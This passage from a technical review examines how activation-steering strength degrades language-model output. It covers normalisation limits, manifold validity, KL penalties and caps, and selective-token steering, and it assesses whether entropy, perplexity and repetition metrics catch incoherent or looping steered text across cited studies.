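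Concept probability was harder to predict. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The result was usually an S-shaped curve, but for some layers and concepts it dipped, sometimes because punctuation had become the most probable next token. One early spike for "evil" occurred because the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". The researchers also told the judge to count any concept-related word as a success, even in a nonsensical sentence, so these curves are a poor measure of quality.

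The prediction about ordinary text matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 for every model. It levelled off at large α, which the simplified model can't explain, because in that model the scores grow in proportion to α and cross-entropy would keep rising without limit.

### When the vector drowns out the prompt

The levelling off comes from normalisation, which the simplified model leaves out. Before each main computation, a transformer rescales the activation to a standard length, and it does so once more before computing the token scores. Just before that last rescaling, the activation is

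h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Those layers only ever receive rescaled inputs, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit and eventually swamps the other two. Rescaling then removes its length and leaves only its direction. As α grows, the scores approach

z → W · norm(v)

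where W is the matrix that converts activations into scores and norm is the rescaling. The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so a request for a poem and a question about arithmetic would produce the same next-token distribution.

Suppose h has length 35, about the average for the Llama model mentioned earlier, and αv has length 350 and is perpendicular to h. If we ignore the later layers, h + αv points within 6 degrees of v.

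In the simplified model, all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M. In a transformer, however, the final rescaling stops the scores from growing, so the limiting distribution might be sharply peaked or spread over thousands of tokens. Its entropy depends on v and W and can't be predicted from the theorem alone.

This limit suggests a consequence for the constancy of information that Taimeskhanov and colleagues neither state nor test. If the experimenter steers every position, including the tokens the model has just generated, and α is large enough for the limit to hold, each new token is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The entropy is then exactly the same at every step, but the text is meaningless, like shuffled prose. Under greedy decoding, the model would repeat one token forever.

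A steered model whose output is worthless could therefore still satisfy entropy rate constancy perfectly. Unusually high or low surprisal under an outside scoring model should still reveal the damage.

The same reasoning implies that as α increases, the steered model's entropy should eventually vary less across positions and across prompts, which can be tested at ordinary steering strengths. The theorem doesn't establish how large α has to be, and most people who steer models stop well before the prompt becomes irrelevant. If the experimenter steers only the prompt, the limit fixes the first generated token but not the later ones, because αv isn't added to their activations.

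### Leaving the region seen in training

Text often deteriorates long before the prompt stops affecting it. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because steering moves activations away from the region that the later layers learned to process. They assume that, for inputs a model handles well, the activations at a given layer lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, and the further it gets from the surface, the less reliably the later layers can process it.

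They represent this with a validity factor D, which is 1 at the surface and falls toward 0 away from it. For positive strengths,

D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−r)

where α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the surface, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and r sets how fast it drops. Negative strengths have their own three values. The account then makes two predictions:

preference log-odds = (aα + b) · D(α) + c

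utility log-odds = b′ · D(α) + c′

Preference is the tendency toward the target concept, and utility is the ability to give a coherent, relevant answer. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering changes preference directly through the term aα, but affects utility only through D.

Suppose α₀ = 0, L = 4, r = 1 and a = 1. Validity, D(α), is then 0.5 at a strength of 2 and 0.1 at a strength of 6, so the push toward the concept, α · D(α), falls from 1 to 0.6. Too much steering can therefore weaken the behaviour it was meant to produce. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, by contrast, the target concept's probability never falls as α rises.

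Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the formulas on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question, they used two ready-made answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. They measured preference by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities and utility by their sum. Utility was generally highest near zero steering, then declined and levelled off. The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

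This support is weaker than it sounds, because the utility formula has eight adjustable constants across the two directions and could fit many smooth curves with a hump. With steering vectors, utility curves fitted on one set of questions usually worked well on another, but one explained only 37% of the variation there, and one preference curve did worse than a flat line. The researchers also inferred the distance to the manifold from the same decline in utility that it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it.

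Utility falls when a model starts writing a third, equally good answer, just as it does when the model writes gibberish, because both take probability away from the two prepared answers. Utility sometimes rose under slight steering. The researchers suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the surface. The formula can accommodate this by moving α₀, but that conflicts with their assumption that validity only falls as steering gets stronger.

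Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window accepts only a finite number of prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one will practically never produce another. This is true of weak steering as well as strong, yet weakly steered text is usually fine. The damage must therefore depend on how far the activation moves, or in which direction, and not simply on its leaving the set that prompts can produce.

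Mishra and colleagues also measured how far steered activations in three small models were from those that each token in the vocabulary would have produced at the same position. The steered activations were far from all of them, but the nearest token was usually the one in the prompt, even at high steering strengths. Steering therefore did not make the activations resemble those of some other prompt. The theorem covers only exact matches, and the researchers leave the question of closeness to future work.

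*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the manifold account as one of several hypotheses. Another is that the steering direction overlaps with unrelated features, so the vector also makes unintended changes. A third is that examples differ in how much steering they need, so a fixed strength is too weak for some and too strong for others.

None of these explanations predicts whether entropy will rise or fall. If the later layers process an activation incorrectly, they could produce a flat distribution, which leads to word salad, or a sharply peaked one, which leads to loops. The manifold account predicts that quality will fall with distance, but not which kind of failure will occur.

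### Limiting the KL divergence

If large changes to the distribution cause the harm, an experimenter could limit those changes directly. Entesari and colleagues do this with a penalty. They add a separate vector at each position just before the model computes its token scores, and they adjust these vectors to raise a reward while keeping divergence low. For a small push, the divergence at one token is approximately

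KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Varₚ(δ)

where δ(x) is the amount that steering adds to the score of token x, and the variance is over the unsteered distribution. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for the cost on ordinary text is the same expression with δ = αM, since the two directions of KL divergence agree for small changes. Raising every score by the same amount costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same. Two vectors of equal length can therefore have very different costs, which is one more reason why α is hard to compare between experiments.

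The approximation works only for small changes. In the toy model, it gives 0.38 bits at α = 1, where the true value is 0.48, and 6.15 bits at α = 4, where the true value is 2.60.

Entesari and colleagues compared several penalties on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The reward is a separate preference model's score for the best response found. The divergence is the total over a response of up to 512 tokens.

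| Method | Reward | Length of steering vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |

The variance penalty made the vectors 28% shorter but cut the divergence by 71%, so it mostly avoided directions that cause large divergence. Rewards varied much more between prompts than between methods, so the ranking by reward is less certain. Penalising length almost eliminated the divergence, but the results were worse than picking the best of many unsteered responses. A small divergence may mean that steering had very little effect.

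These divergences come from running the steered model on text that the unsteered model generated. They don't measure what happens after the steered model's own output has created an unusual context, where loops and nonsense usually develop.

Capping KL(p‖q) is simpler than adding a penalty. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, tries a fixed list of strengths and uses the largest one that keeps KL(p‖q) below a threshold. Because this choice depends on the model's current distribution, the method can steer more strongly in some contexts than in others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' moving peaks are a reason to vary the strength in this way.

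This is the reverse of the divergence in the surprisal identity, and the two directions are sensitive to different faults. When the toy model collapses onto "fly", KL(q‖p) is 1 bit, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because the steered model gives zero probability to words that the unsteered model would use half the time. Nonsense affects KL(q‖p) more. If steering moves 1.9% of the probability to garbled words whose combined probability was one in a million, KL(p‖q) is only about 0.02 nats, while KL(q‖p) is about 0.17 nats. A cap of 0.02 nats on KL(p‖q) would therefore prevent a collapse but allow a garbled word roughly every 50 tokens.

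The choice of vector also affects how much divergence a given change in behaviour requires. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B to replace verbs such as "maintain" with third-person forms such as "maintains". Ordinary addition also gave a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to". Their alternative, dual steering, applies the change to the average output vector of the predicted tokens (a token's output vector is its row of the matrix W). They prove that, if a solution exists, dual steering reaches a chosen level of the target concept with the smallest possible KL(p‖q). The proof assumes that a linear formula identifies the concept correctly from every possible activation, which is a strong assumption for concepts such as honesty.

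Even a well-chosen cap only limits the divergence at each token. By Pinsker's inequality, if that divergence is at most 0.02 nats, no group of tokens can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points of probability. Over 500 tokens, though, the total could reach 10 nats, enough for the steered model to write texts that the unsteered model almost never would. A cap also can't end a loop that has already begun, because the divergence is small by then.

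## Measured entropy and perplexity as steering strength rises

No published study compares the surprisal profiles of steered and human text, so the evidence on steering strength is mostly average perplexities for whole responses, plus a few curves over short windows.

A short scoring window can miss most of a response. When Herbster and colleagues steered a model toward compassion with a fixed vector, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. Their 50-token window covered about 5% of these longer responses, so later repetition or drift could not affect the score. Honesty steering barely changed response length, but with a fixed vector it raised surprisal at high strengths.

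### Branching factor in Gemma 2

Jafari and colleagues tracked entropy at each step while steering Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models toward nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings. Each text began with "I think" and continued for 30 tokens. They derived the steering vectors from either a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder, and applied them at layer 12 by addition or rotation. They varied the steering strength, α, from 0 to 320 in steps of 20. Excluding zero, these settings give 1,152 combinations. The paper also reports a total of 2,304 runs, twice as many, possibly because two judges scored the texts.

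The plots show a running average of the branching factor:

B̄(T) = (1/T) Σₜ exp(Hₜ), summed over the first T tokens

A running average changes slowly, so a loop that begins late would look like a gradual decline. For example, if the branching factor is 10 for the first 20 tokens and then drops to 1, the average at token 30 is still 7.

The same α also produces a different amount of steering under each method. Addition multiplies the steering vector by α. Rotation turns the activation toward the steering vector by α/320 of the angle between them, so the activation turns halfway at α = 160 and points along the vector at α = 320.

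Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text for coherence and for how well it expressed the concept. Jafari and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. With a sparse-autoencoder vector for London in the smaller model, the branching factor rose clearly with α under rotation but not under addition. The best score was 0.24 under rotation and 0.06 under addition.

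In this example, successful steering raised the model's entropy. However, Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their plotted examples by hand, so the plots can't show how common the pattern is. The two runs also used different steering methods, and rotation might raise entropy whether or not the steering succeeds.

### Useful variety and meaningless flattening

To tell a useful rise in entropy from a meaningless one, Jafari and colleagues check whether the probabilities have moved toward the concept. They convert the steering vector itself into a distribution over tokens, q, using the matrix that normally converts final activations into scores. They convert the activation at the steered layer in the same way, giving p before steering and p̂ after it, and compute

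Diff = KL(p‖q) − KL(p̂‖q)

A positive value means that steering brought the distribution closer to the concept.

Suppose a model has written "Birds can" and gives "fly" and "sing" a probability of 1/2 each. A steering vector for water has a distribution q that gives 1/4 each to "swim" and "dive", 1/8 each to "fly" and "sing", 1/32 each to "of" and "the", and the rest to other water words.

| Next-token distribution | Branching factor | KL divergence from q (bits) | Diff (bits) |
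|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: fly, sing (½ each) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Useful variety: fly, sing, swim, dive (¼ each) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flattening: fly, sing, of, the (¼ each) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of steering double the branching factor, but only the one that adds water words reduces the divergence.

The test works less well when the branching factors differ, because

KL(p‖q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x) − H(p)

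Higher entropy alone lowers the divergence, unless the added tokens are improbable enough under q to cancel the effect. If "of" and "the" each had probability ⅛ under q, the same pointless flattening would cut the divergence from 2 bits to 1 and look like partial success.

Jafari and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example by comparing two runs with nearly identical branching-factor curves. Both runs steered the larger model toward Christianity with a difference-of-means vector. Rotation at α = 100 moved the distribution toward the concept and scored 0.22, while addition at α = 260 barely moved it and scored 0.11. They also chose this pair deliberately, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

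The divergence also measures vocabulary, not grammar, so a jumble of religious words could come close to q. The calculation uses layer 12, where the steering happens, so it leaves out the later layers' effect on the activation.

### Predicting the judges' scores

In a more systematic test using all the combinations, Jafari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a text's score from α and summary statistics of its branching-factor and KL curves. They used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The model explained 47% of the variation (R²) in GPT-4o mini's scores and 54% in Gemini's, with average errors of 0.053 and 0.087.

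These results show that the measurements and α together help predict quality. It is unclear how much entropy contributes, because α is one of the predictors. Strong steering tends to ruin text, so a forest given only α might predict quality fairly well, and the main results don't include that comparison.

A low score could mean either that the text was incoherent or that it was fluent but ignored the concept, so the regression can't establish that entropy detects incoherence. The regression also doesn't provide an early warning, because it uses measurements from all 30 tokens of a 30-token text.

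Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For coherence alone, the largest attention probability just after the steered layer was a good signal, correlating at 0.71 with GPT-4o mini's ratings and 0.72 with Gemini's. Later layers showed no comparable correlation.

### Steering for entropy itself

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare introduced entropic activation steering in 2024 to change uncertainty directly. They applied it to language-model agents that had to choose between actions with uncertain rewards. Their steering vector made the agents' choices more varied, but a shuffled version did not. Shuffling a vector's entries changes its direction but not its length, so the vector's length can't explain the result.

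This is entropy over actions, which can change without much change in the wording, since an agent can explain a random choice in predictable prose. G. and Lindsey provide better evidence that direction matters for next-token entropy. They steered along the model's representation of surprisal, which raised or lowered entropy depending on the direction.

### Perplexity at moderate strengths

At moderate strengths, the reported increases in perplexity are small. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers Llama models toward values such as fairness or tradition, one per answer, and has another model combine the answers. For each input, it uses the smallest steering strength at which a probe, a small classifier, detects the value with high confidence.

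Steering raised perplexity by about 15%, from 13.98 to 16.05. Zheng and colleagues don't name the scoring model alongside these figures, so steering may have distorted the scores as well as the text.

They conclude that steering does minimal damage. But their fluency results show that a modest average can accompany quite different faults. The probe-based method had a repetition rate of 17.3% and a gibberish rate of 0.7%. A simpler method that averages activations had 15.3% repetition and 11.9% gibberish, and one based on the main direction of variation had 0.3% repetition and 6.8% gibberish. Without unsteered rates for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the repetition and gibberish came from steering.

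Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) name their scoring model and compare perplexity with judged fluency in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct toward values such as social justice and scientific accuracy while it answered questions about climate. The vectors for different values overlap, so steering toward one also promotes the others. To cancel the overlap, they adjust the mix of vectors, which requires larger coefficients.

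The same Llama model, with steering off, scored each response without the question in its context. Over 50 questions, mean perplexity was 2.27 for unsteered answers, 2.48 for ordinary steering and 2.60 for corrected steering. GPT-4o's average fluency ratings, on a 1 to 5 scale, were 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00 respectively. Compared with ordinary steering, the correction raised perplexity slightly without lowering fluency.

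These perplexities are far lower than those in *VISPA*, but that doesn't mean the writing is better. Pan and colleagues generated the steered text greedily and scored it with the same model. Both choices lower perplexity, so only the changes within each study are informative.

A second comparison, on 100 questions, included an unsteered model instructed to emphasise the target value. The effect in the table is the rate at which a judge found more emphasis on the target value than in the unsteered answer, minus the average rate for the other values. The scoring model is again unsteered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

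| Version | Effect (percentage points) | Median perplexity | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Instruction only | 17.1 | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Corrected steering, α = 26 | 12.9 | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Instruction and steering, α = 13 | 27.7 | 2.49 | 3.99 |
| Instruction and steering, α = 26 | 37.3 | 2.79 | 4.01 |

Doubling α from 13 to 26 with the instruction in place raised perplexity from 2.49 to 2.79 but left fluency unchanged, probably because the answers emphasised an unusual value more but were still well written. The five-point fluency scale might miss small faults, however. The instruction alone also raised perplexity, which suggests that some of the increase comes from the behaviour rather than from intervening on activations. This comparison isn't quite fair, because Pan and colleagues sampled the instruction-only answers at a temperature of 0.7, which by itself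 tends to raise perplexity.

### Collapse when steering several layers

Steering several layers at full strength can raise perplexity much more. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered up to five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. The models answered yes-or-no questions about six personality traits and then wrote 200-token explanations. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, scored the explanations.

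Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a rise of more than 100 perplexity points as a severe failure. They found 942, and 915 of them came from steering Llama at full strength in every chosen layer on the trait "desire to create allies". Of these 915, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The median rise was 810 points. No other combination of model, trait and strength had more than 17 failures.

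One reason that extra layers matter so much is that their vectors point in similar directions. In the middle layers of Llama, where steering worked best, the average cosine between vectors was 0.65 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones). If K vectors have equal length and the layers between them leave the pushes unchanged, the combined push, measured in lengths of one vector, is

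√(K + 0.65 · K(K − 1))

For five layers, the total is about 4.2, compared with 2.2 if the vectors were perpendicular. Dividing each vector by √5 would reduce the total to 1.9.

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this kind of reduction by dividing the strength in each layer by √K. With four layers chosen for their average effect, perplexity rose by a mean of 3.20 across the six Llama traits, compared with 142.57 at full strength. The reduced strength also raised the probability of the answer that matched the trait by 10 percentage points, whereas full strength lowered it by 4. Strong steering had therefore damaged both the writing and the intended behaviour, as the validity account of Xu, Wu and colleagues predicts.

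The effect of a given steering strength depends on the model and on which layers are steered. The choices of layers that made Llama collapse left Aya largely unaffected, and steering one layer changed Aya's token scores only about a tenth as much as Llama's. Ranking layers by their usefulness across all inputs produced no severe failures in either model, but it also had the weakest effect on the answers.

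The high perplexity of the collapsed explanations is unexpected because they were repetitive, and exact loops usually have low surprisal. Perhaps the repetition was too irregular for GPT-2 Medium to predict, or the repeated material was so strange that its first appearance dominated the average. A surprisal profile would distinguish these two possibilities, since surprisal would stay high throughout in the first case and start high and then drop in the second.

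### Steering only some tokens

Steering every token may be unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, kept the vector and its strength fixed and varied which tokens received it. One rule picks tokens at random. Another picks those whose activations agree least with the target behaviour. A third, which uses feedback, is more likely to steer a token if recent tokens have also fallen short of the target:

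probability of steering = p₀ + κₚ · eₜ + κᵢ · ēₜ (limited to between 0 and 1)

Here eₜ is the current token's shortfall from the target, and ēₜ is an average of the shortfalls that gives recent ones more weight. The other letters are constants, including p₀, which sets the overall share of steered tokens.

The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B with a toxicity-reducing vector while it followed ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and rose to 41.2 when every token was steered. The paper does not identify the model used to compute perplexity alongside these figures.

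| Share of tokens steered | Random tokens | Least aligned tokens | Feedback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Perplexity depends heavily on which tokens are steered, even when α and the number of steered tokens are the same. Steering a random 80% of tokens raised perplexity almost as much as steering all of them, while the feedback rule avoided most of the increase. A plot of perplexity against α alone would not show this difference.

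The increase under full steering probably comes more from damage than from a change of subject, since ordinary instructions leave little toxicity to remove. Other measures support this. The score for repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.91 to 0.68. Two language models used as judges chose the fully steered answer over the unsteered one only 43% and 45% of the time.

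Repetition and perplexity both rose, although repetition normally lowers perplexity. The text must therefore have become less predictable in other ways. Because average perplexity combines these opposing effects, it may understate how much the surprisal profile changed.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering the tokens where next-token entropy was highest, on the theory that a model is easiest to influence when it is uncertain. With half the tokens steered, perplexity was 28.1, compared with 30.2 for randomly chosen tokens, a difference within the variation between runs. In separate tests of behaviour, this rule was among the least effective when few tokens could be steered, so high entropy seems to be a poor guide to where steering will help.

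### Restoring the activation's length

One safeguard rescales each steered activation to its original length:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

The double bars stand for length. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' limit, a large αv swamps the contributions of later layers. Rescaling prevents this but doesn't undo the change in direction. After very strong steering, the activation still points almost exactly along v and has lost most of what it encoded about the prompt.

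The experiments suggest that restoring the activations' length after steering doesn't guarantee normal text. Eshraghi and colleagues did this in every steered version and added two other safeguards, but perplexity still rose by 79% when they steered every token. They didn't test versions without the length correction in the same comparison, so the increase might have been larger without it. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the length of Llama's final-layer activations stayed flat while its explanations collapsed into repetition.

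Jafari and colleagues make the best case for preserving length. Both judges scored rotation higher than addition in three of the four combinations of model and vector type. For example, GPT-4o mini gave difference-of-means vectors in the smaller model an average score of 0.28 with rotation and 0.22 with addition. Rotation did no better with sparse-autoencoder vectors in the larger model. Since α sets an angle in rotation and a distance in addition, some of the advantage could come from rotation having had a more suitable range of strengths.

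### Long narratives and fading steering

Most of these experiments use short answers, where a disturbance has little time to build up or disappear. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it wrote stories of up to 400 tokens. They wanted prose that makes ordinary things seem strange, as the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch do. They derived the steering vector from pairs of passages describing similar scenes, one plainly and one strangely.

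They found that steering at constant strength built up over a passage and led to repetition, because each altered token influences all the later ones. They therefore faded the vector out with a cosine curve:

strength at token t = α · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/200)) for t below 200, and zero afterwards

Steering strength falls to half by token 100 and to zero by token 200, so the total steering equals about 100 tokens at full strength. The model writes the second half of the story without steering and has a chance to recover.

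Even with fading, the stories changed abruptly as α rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them on several five-point scales. Between α = 2 and α = 6, the prose became more literary, with richer imagery, but hardly any stranger, and coherence stayed at about 4.0 to 4.6. Between α = 7.5 and α = 8, strangeness rose from 2.5 to 3.5 and coherence dropped from 3.8 to about 2.7. No strength of this single vector gave both high strangeness and high coherence. Mistral 7B, another open model, showed the same two regimes, but the change came at a lower strength, between α = 4 and α = 6.

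A sharp change like this would fit the sudden failures that self-reinforcing repetition can cause, and is hard to reconcile with a smooth dose–response curve.

Steering two neighbouring layers avoided some of the trade-off between strangeness and coherence. Vechtomova and colleagues kept the first vector at α = 6 in layer 13 and added a second vector, for impossible events, in layer 14. With the second vector at strengths of 3 to 4.5, strangeness was mostly between 2.0 and 3.3, and coherence generally stayed above the level it reached when single-vector steering collapsed. One story contains the lines "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now." At a strength of 5, some stories broke down into phrases such as "The sound of the sound of the sound".

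Both passages repeat themselves, and an outside model might assign both low surprisal after the first few words. Only the first does what the researchers wanted. Six human readers who did not know how each story was written rated the two-vector stories as stranger on average than ordinary ones, but still coherent.

Fading also makes average perplexity harder to interpret. A story with a very unusual opening and a normal second half could have the same average as one that is slightly odd throughout. Vechtomova and colleagues computed token-level surprisal with the smallest GPT-2 model, but they based their account of the two regimes on Claude's ratings. If a model recovers fully once steering stops, the surprisal of its text after token 200 should return to the range for unsteered stories. Surprisal may not return to that range, because the model is still continuing from the strange opening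 in its context.

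## Whether entropy and perplexity identify incoherent or repetitive steered text

Average perplexity often rises as steering gets stronger, but a useful detector must distinguish incoherent or repetitive texts from sound ones generated at the same steering strength. Jafari and colleagues' regression couldn't isolate this ability because it included the steering strength, α, as a predictor.

### Perplexity and fluency across 48 conditions

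Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity directly with judged fluency. They tried five ways of making a model write about a concept: prompting, fine-tuning on 400 sentences, and the steering methods of Li and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and Rodríguez and colleagues. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They chose 60 concepts, including carrots, socks and golf, and generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept, using generic prompts such as "Tell a story".

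A larger language model rated each continuation's fluency as 0, 1 or 2. To check this judge, the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores matched the judge's in 1,004 cases, differed by one point in 169 and differed by two in 15. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62, so the judge is a decent but imperfect substitute for human readers.

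Macocco and colleagues ran each of the eight model versions unmodified and under five methods, then averaged the scores within each of these 48 conditions. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Fluency had a correlation of 0.81 with the type-token ratio and 0 with perplexity, as scored by an outside model.

This result counts against perplexity as a measure of fluency, though pooling the conditions may exaggerate the problem. Half of the conditions used instruction-tuned models, which were mostly unaffected by the steering and stayed fluent. These models also tended to write shorter texts with a more varied vocabulary, which raises both perplexity and the type-token ratio. Among the base models alone, perplexity might still track fluency, and the type-token ratio might track it less well.

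A correlation between averages also doesn't measure how well a score detects individual broken texts. Suppose that at one steering setting, 90 coherent texts each average 2 nats per token and 10 incoherent ones each average 6, for an overall average of 2.4. At another setting, all 100 texts are fluent but slightly unusual, and each averages 2.4 nats. The two settings have the same overall average, but a threshold of 4 nats would flag every incoherent text. A score could also rank the settings well but flag the wrong texts within each one.

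Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their correlation doesn't support the first claim, because it is a comparison between conditions. They base the second claim on examples.

### Errors in both directions

A 3-billion-parameter model steered toward carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. After the first repeat, an outside model can predict almost every word, which lowers the text's perplexity. By contrast, Macocco and colleagues give an example of fluent writing that gets a high perplexity because it is original. A model fine-tuned on sentences about socks described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". A scoring model sees only the text, so it would give this sentence the same perplexity if steering had produced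 it.

One remedy is to combine perplexity with a measure of repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes such a score for explanations written by AI:

score = (distinct word pairs / all word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

The denominator is the average surprisal in nats. A loop should score badly because it contains few distinct pairs, and word salad because its surprisal is high. The table applies the formula to three carrot texts, using perplexities from Macocco and colleagues and simple word counts for everything else.

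| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Share of distinct word pairs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Plain statement about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The loop ranks best of the three by perplexity and last by the other measures. But a jumble of words with no repeated pairs and a perplexity of 50 would also get a combined score of 0.26, so the formula identifies loops but doesn't distinguish nonsense from an unusual question.

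The type-token ratio can't detect disorder, since shuffling a text's words leaves the ratio unchanged. It also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so comparisons need texts of equal length. Its high correlation with fluency probably arises because the most common failure in the experiment was repeating the target concept. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect the subtler damage done by better steering methods.

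Repetition measures also worked well for summaries. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered 13 models while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Of the automatic measures of fluency, the share of distinct word pairs responded most to steering at moderate strengths. The table shows averages over 250 summaries steered toward simpler language. GPT-5 mini rated their fluency and faithfulness to the source from 0 to 1.

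| Steering strength | Judged fluency | Share of distinct word pairs | Judged faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, fluency stayed the same but the share of distinct pairs fell, probably because simple language reuses a small vocabulary. A strict repetition threshold would therefore flag some summaries for the simple language that the steering was meant to produce.

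### When perplexity agrees with readers

Cross-entropy closely tracked human judgments of fluency in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods for rewriting part of a prompt to change a model's behavior. In one task, the methods changed a single sentence in a short story to make a chosen word more likely later on. Five people rated the fluency of 80 of these sentences from 0 to 5, and the average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy.

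These sentences did not come from a steered model, and their flaws differed from those of steered text. Three of the four methods repeatedly swapped tokens to strengthen an effect on the model, which can produce strings such as "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". GPT-4o wrote the remaining quarter in ordinary prose, so the sample ranged from fluent sentences to jumbled ones. It probably contained few repetitive loops, and more of them would have weakened the correlation.

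Graham and colleagues knew about the problem with loops and accepted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. If these values are in nats, as their formula suggests, the range corresponds to perplexities from about 20 to 8,100. This range would exclude the carrot loop, at 1.5 nats, but also the plain statement about vitamin A, at 1.6 nats. The question about the carrot's sound would pass. The two studies used different scoring models and different kinds of text, so the limits from one don't transfer to the other.

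Whether the scoring includes the prompt can matter as much as the limits. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tested whether perplexity could separate a model's own unsteered news summaries from human ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than one from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For four models, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 when the scoring included the prompt and the article, and between 0.32 and 0.52 when it didn't.

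This test measured authorship, not quality, but the choice of whether to score text with its question also affects checks on steered text. A polished answer to the wrong question can have ordinary surprisal when scored alone, but its surprisal should be higher when the scoring model is also given the question.

### Steering that lowers perplexity

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tried to use steering as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as machine-written. He steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B toward formality, positive sentiment or complexity, with a random direction as a control. He set the size of each steering vector to a fraction α of the activation's length, so that the same α gave roughly the same steering strength in both models. For each setting, he generated 600 texts of up to 150 tokens.

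To detect the watermark, he ran each text through the unsteered model, averaged its activations and trained a linear classifier to separate steered from unsteered text. Another program paraphrased the texts first, since a useful watermark has to survive rewriting. The table gives some of the results. The perplexity ratio compares the perplexity of steered text with that of unsteered text, both measured with the unsteered model.

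| Model, direction and α | Perplexity ratio | Distortion d | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentiment, 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Llama, sentiment, 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Llama, random, 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Llama, random, 0.4 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
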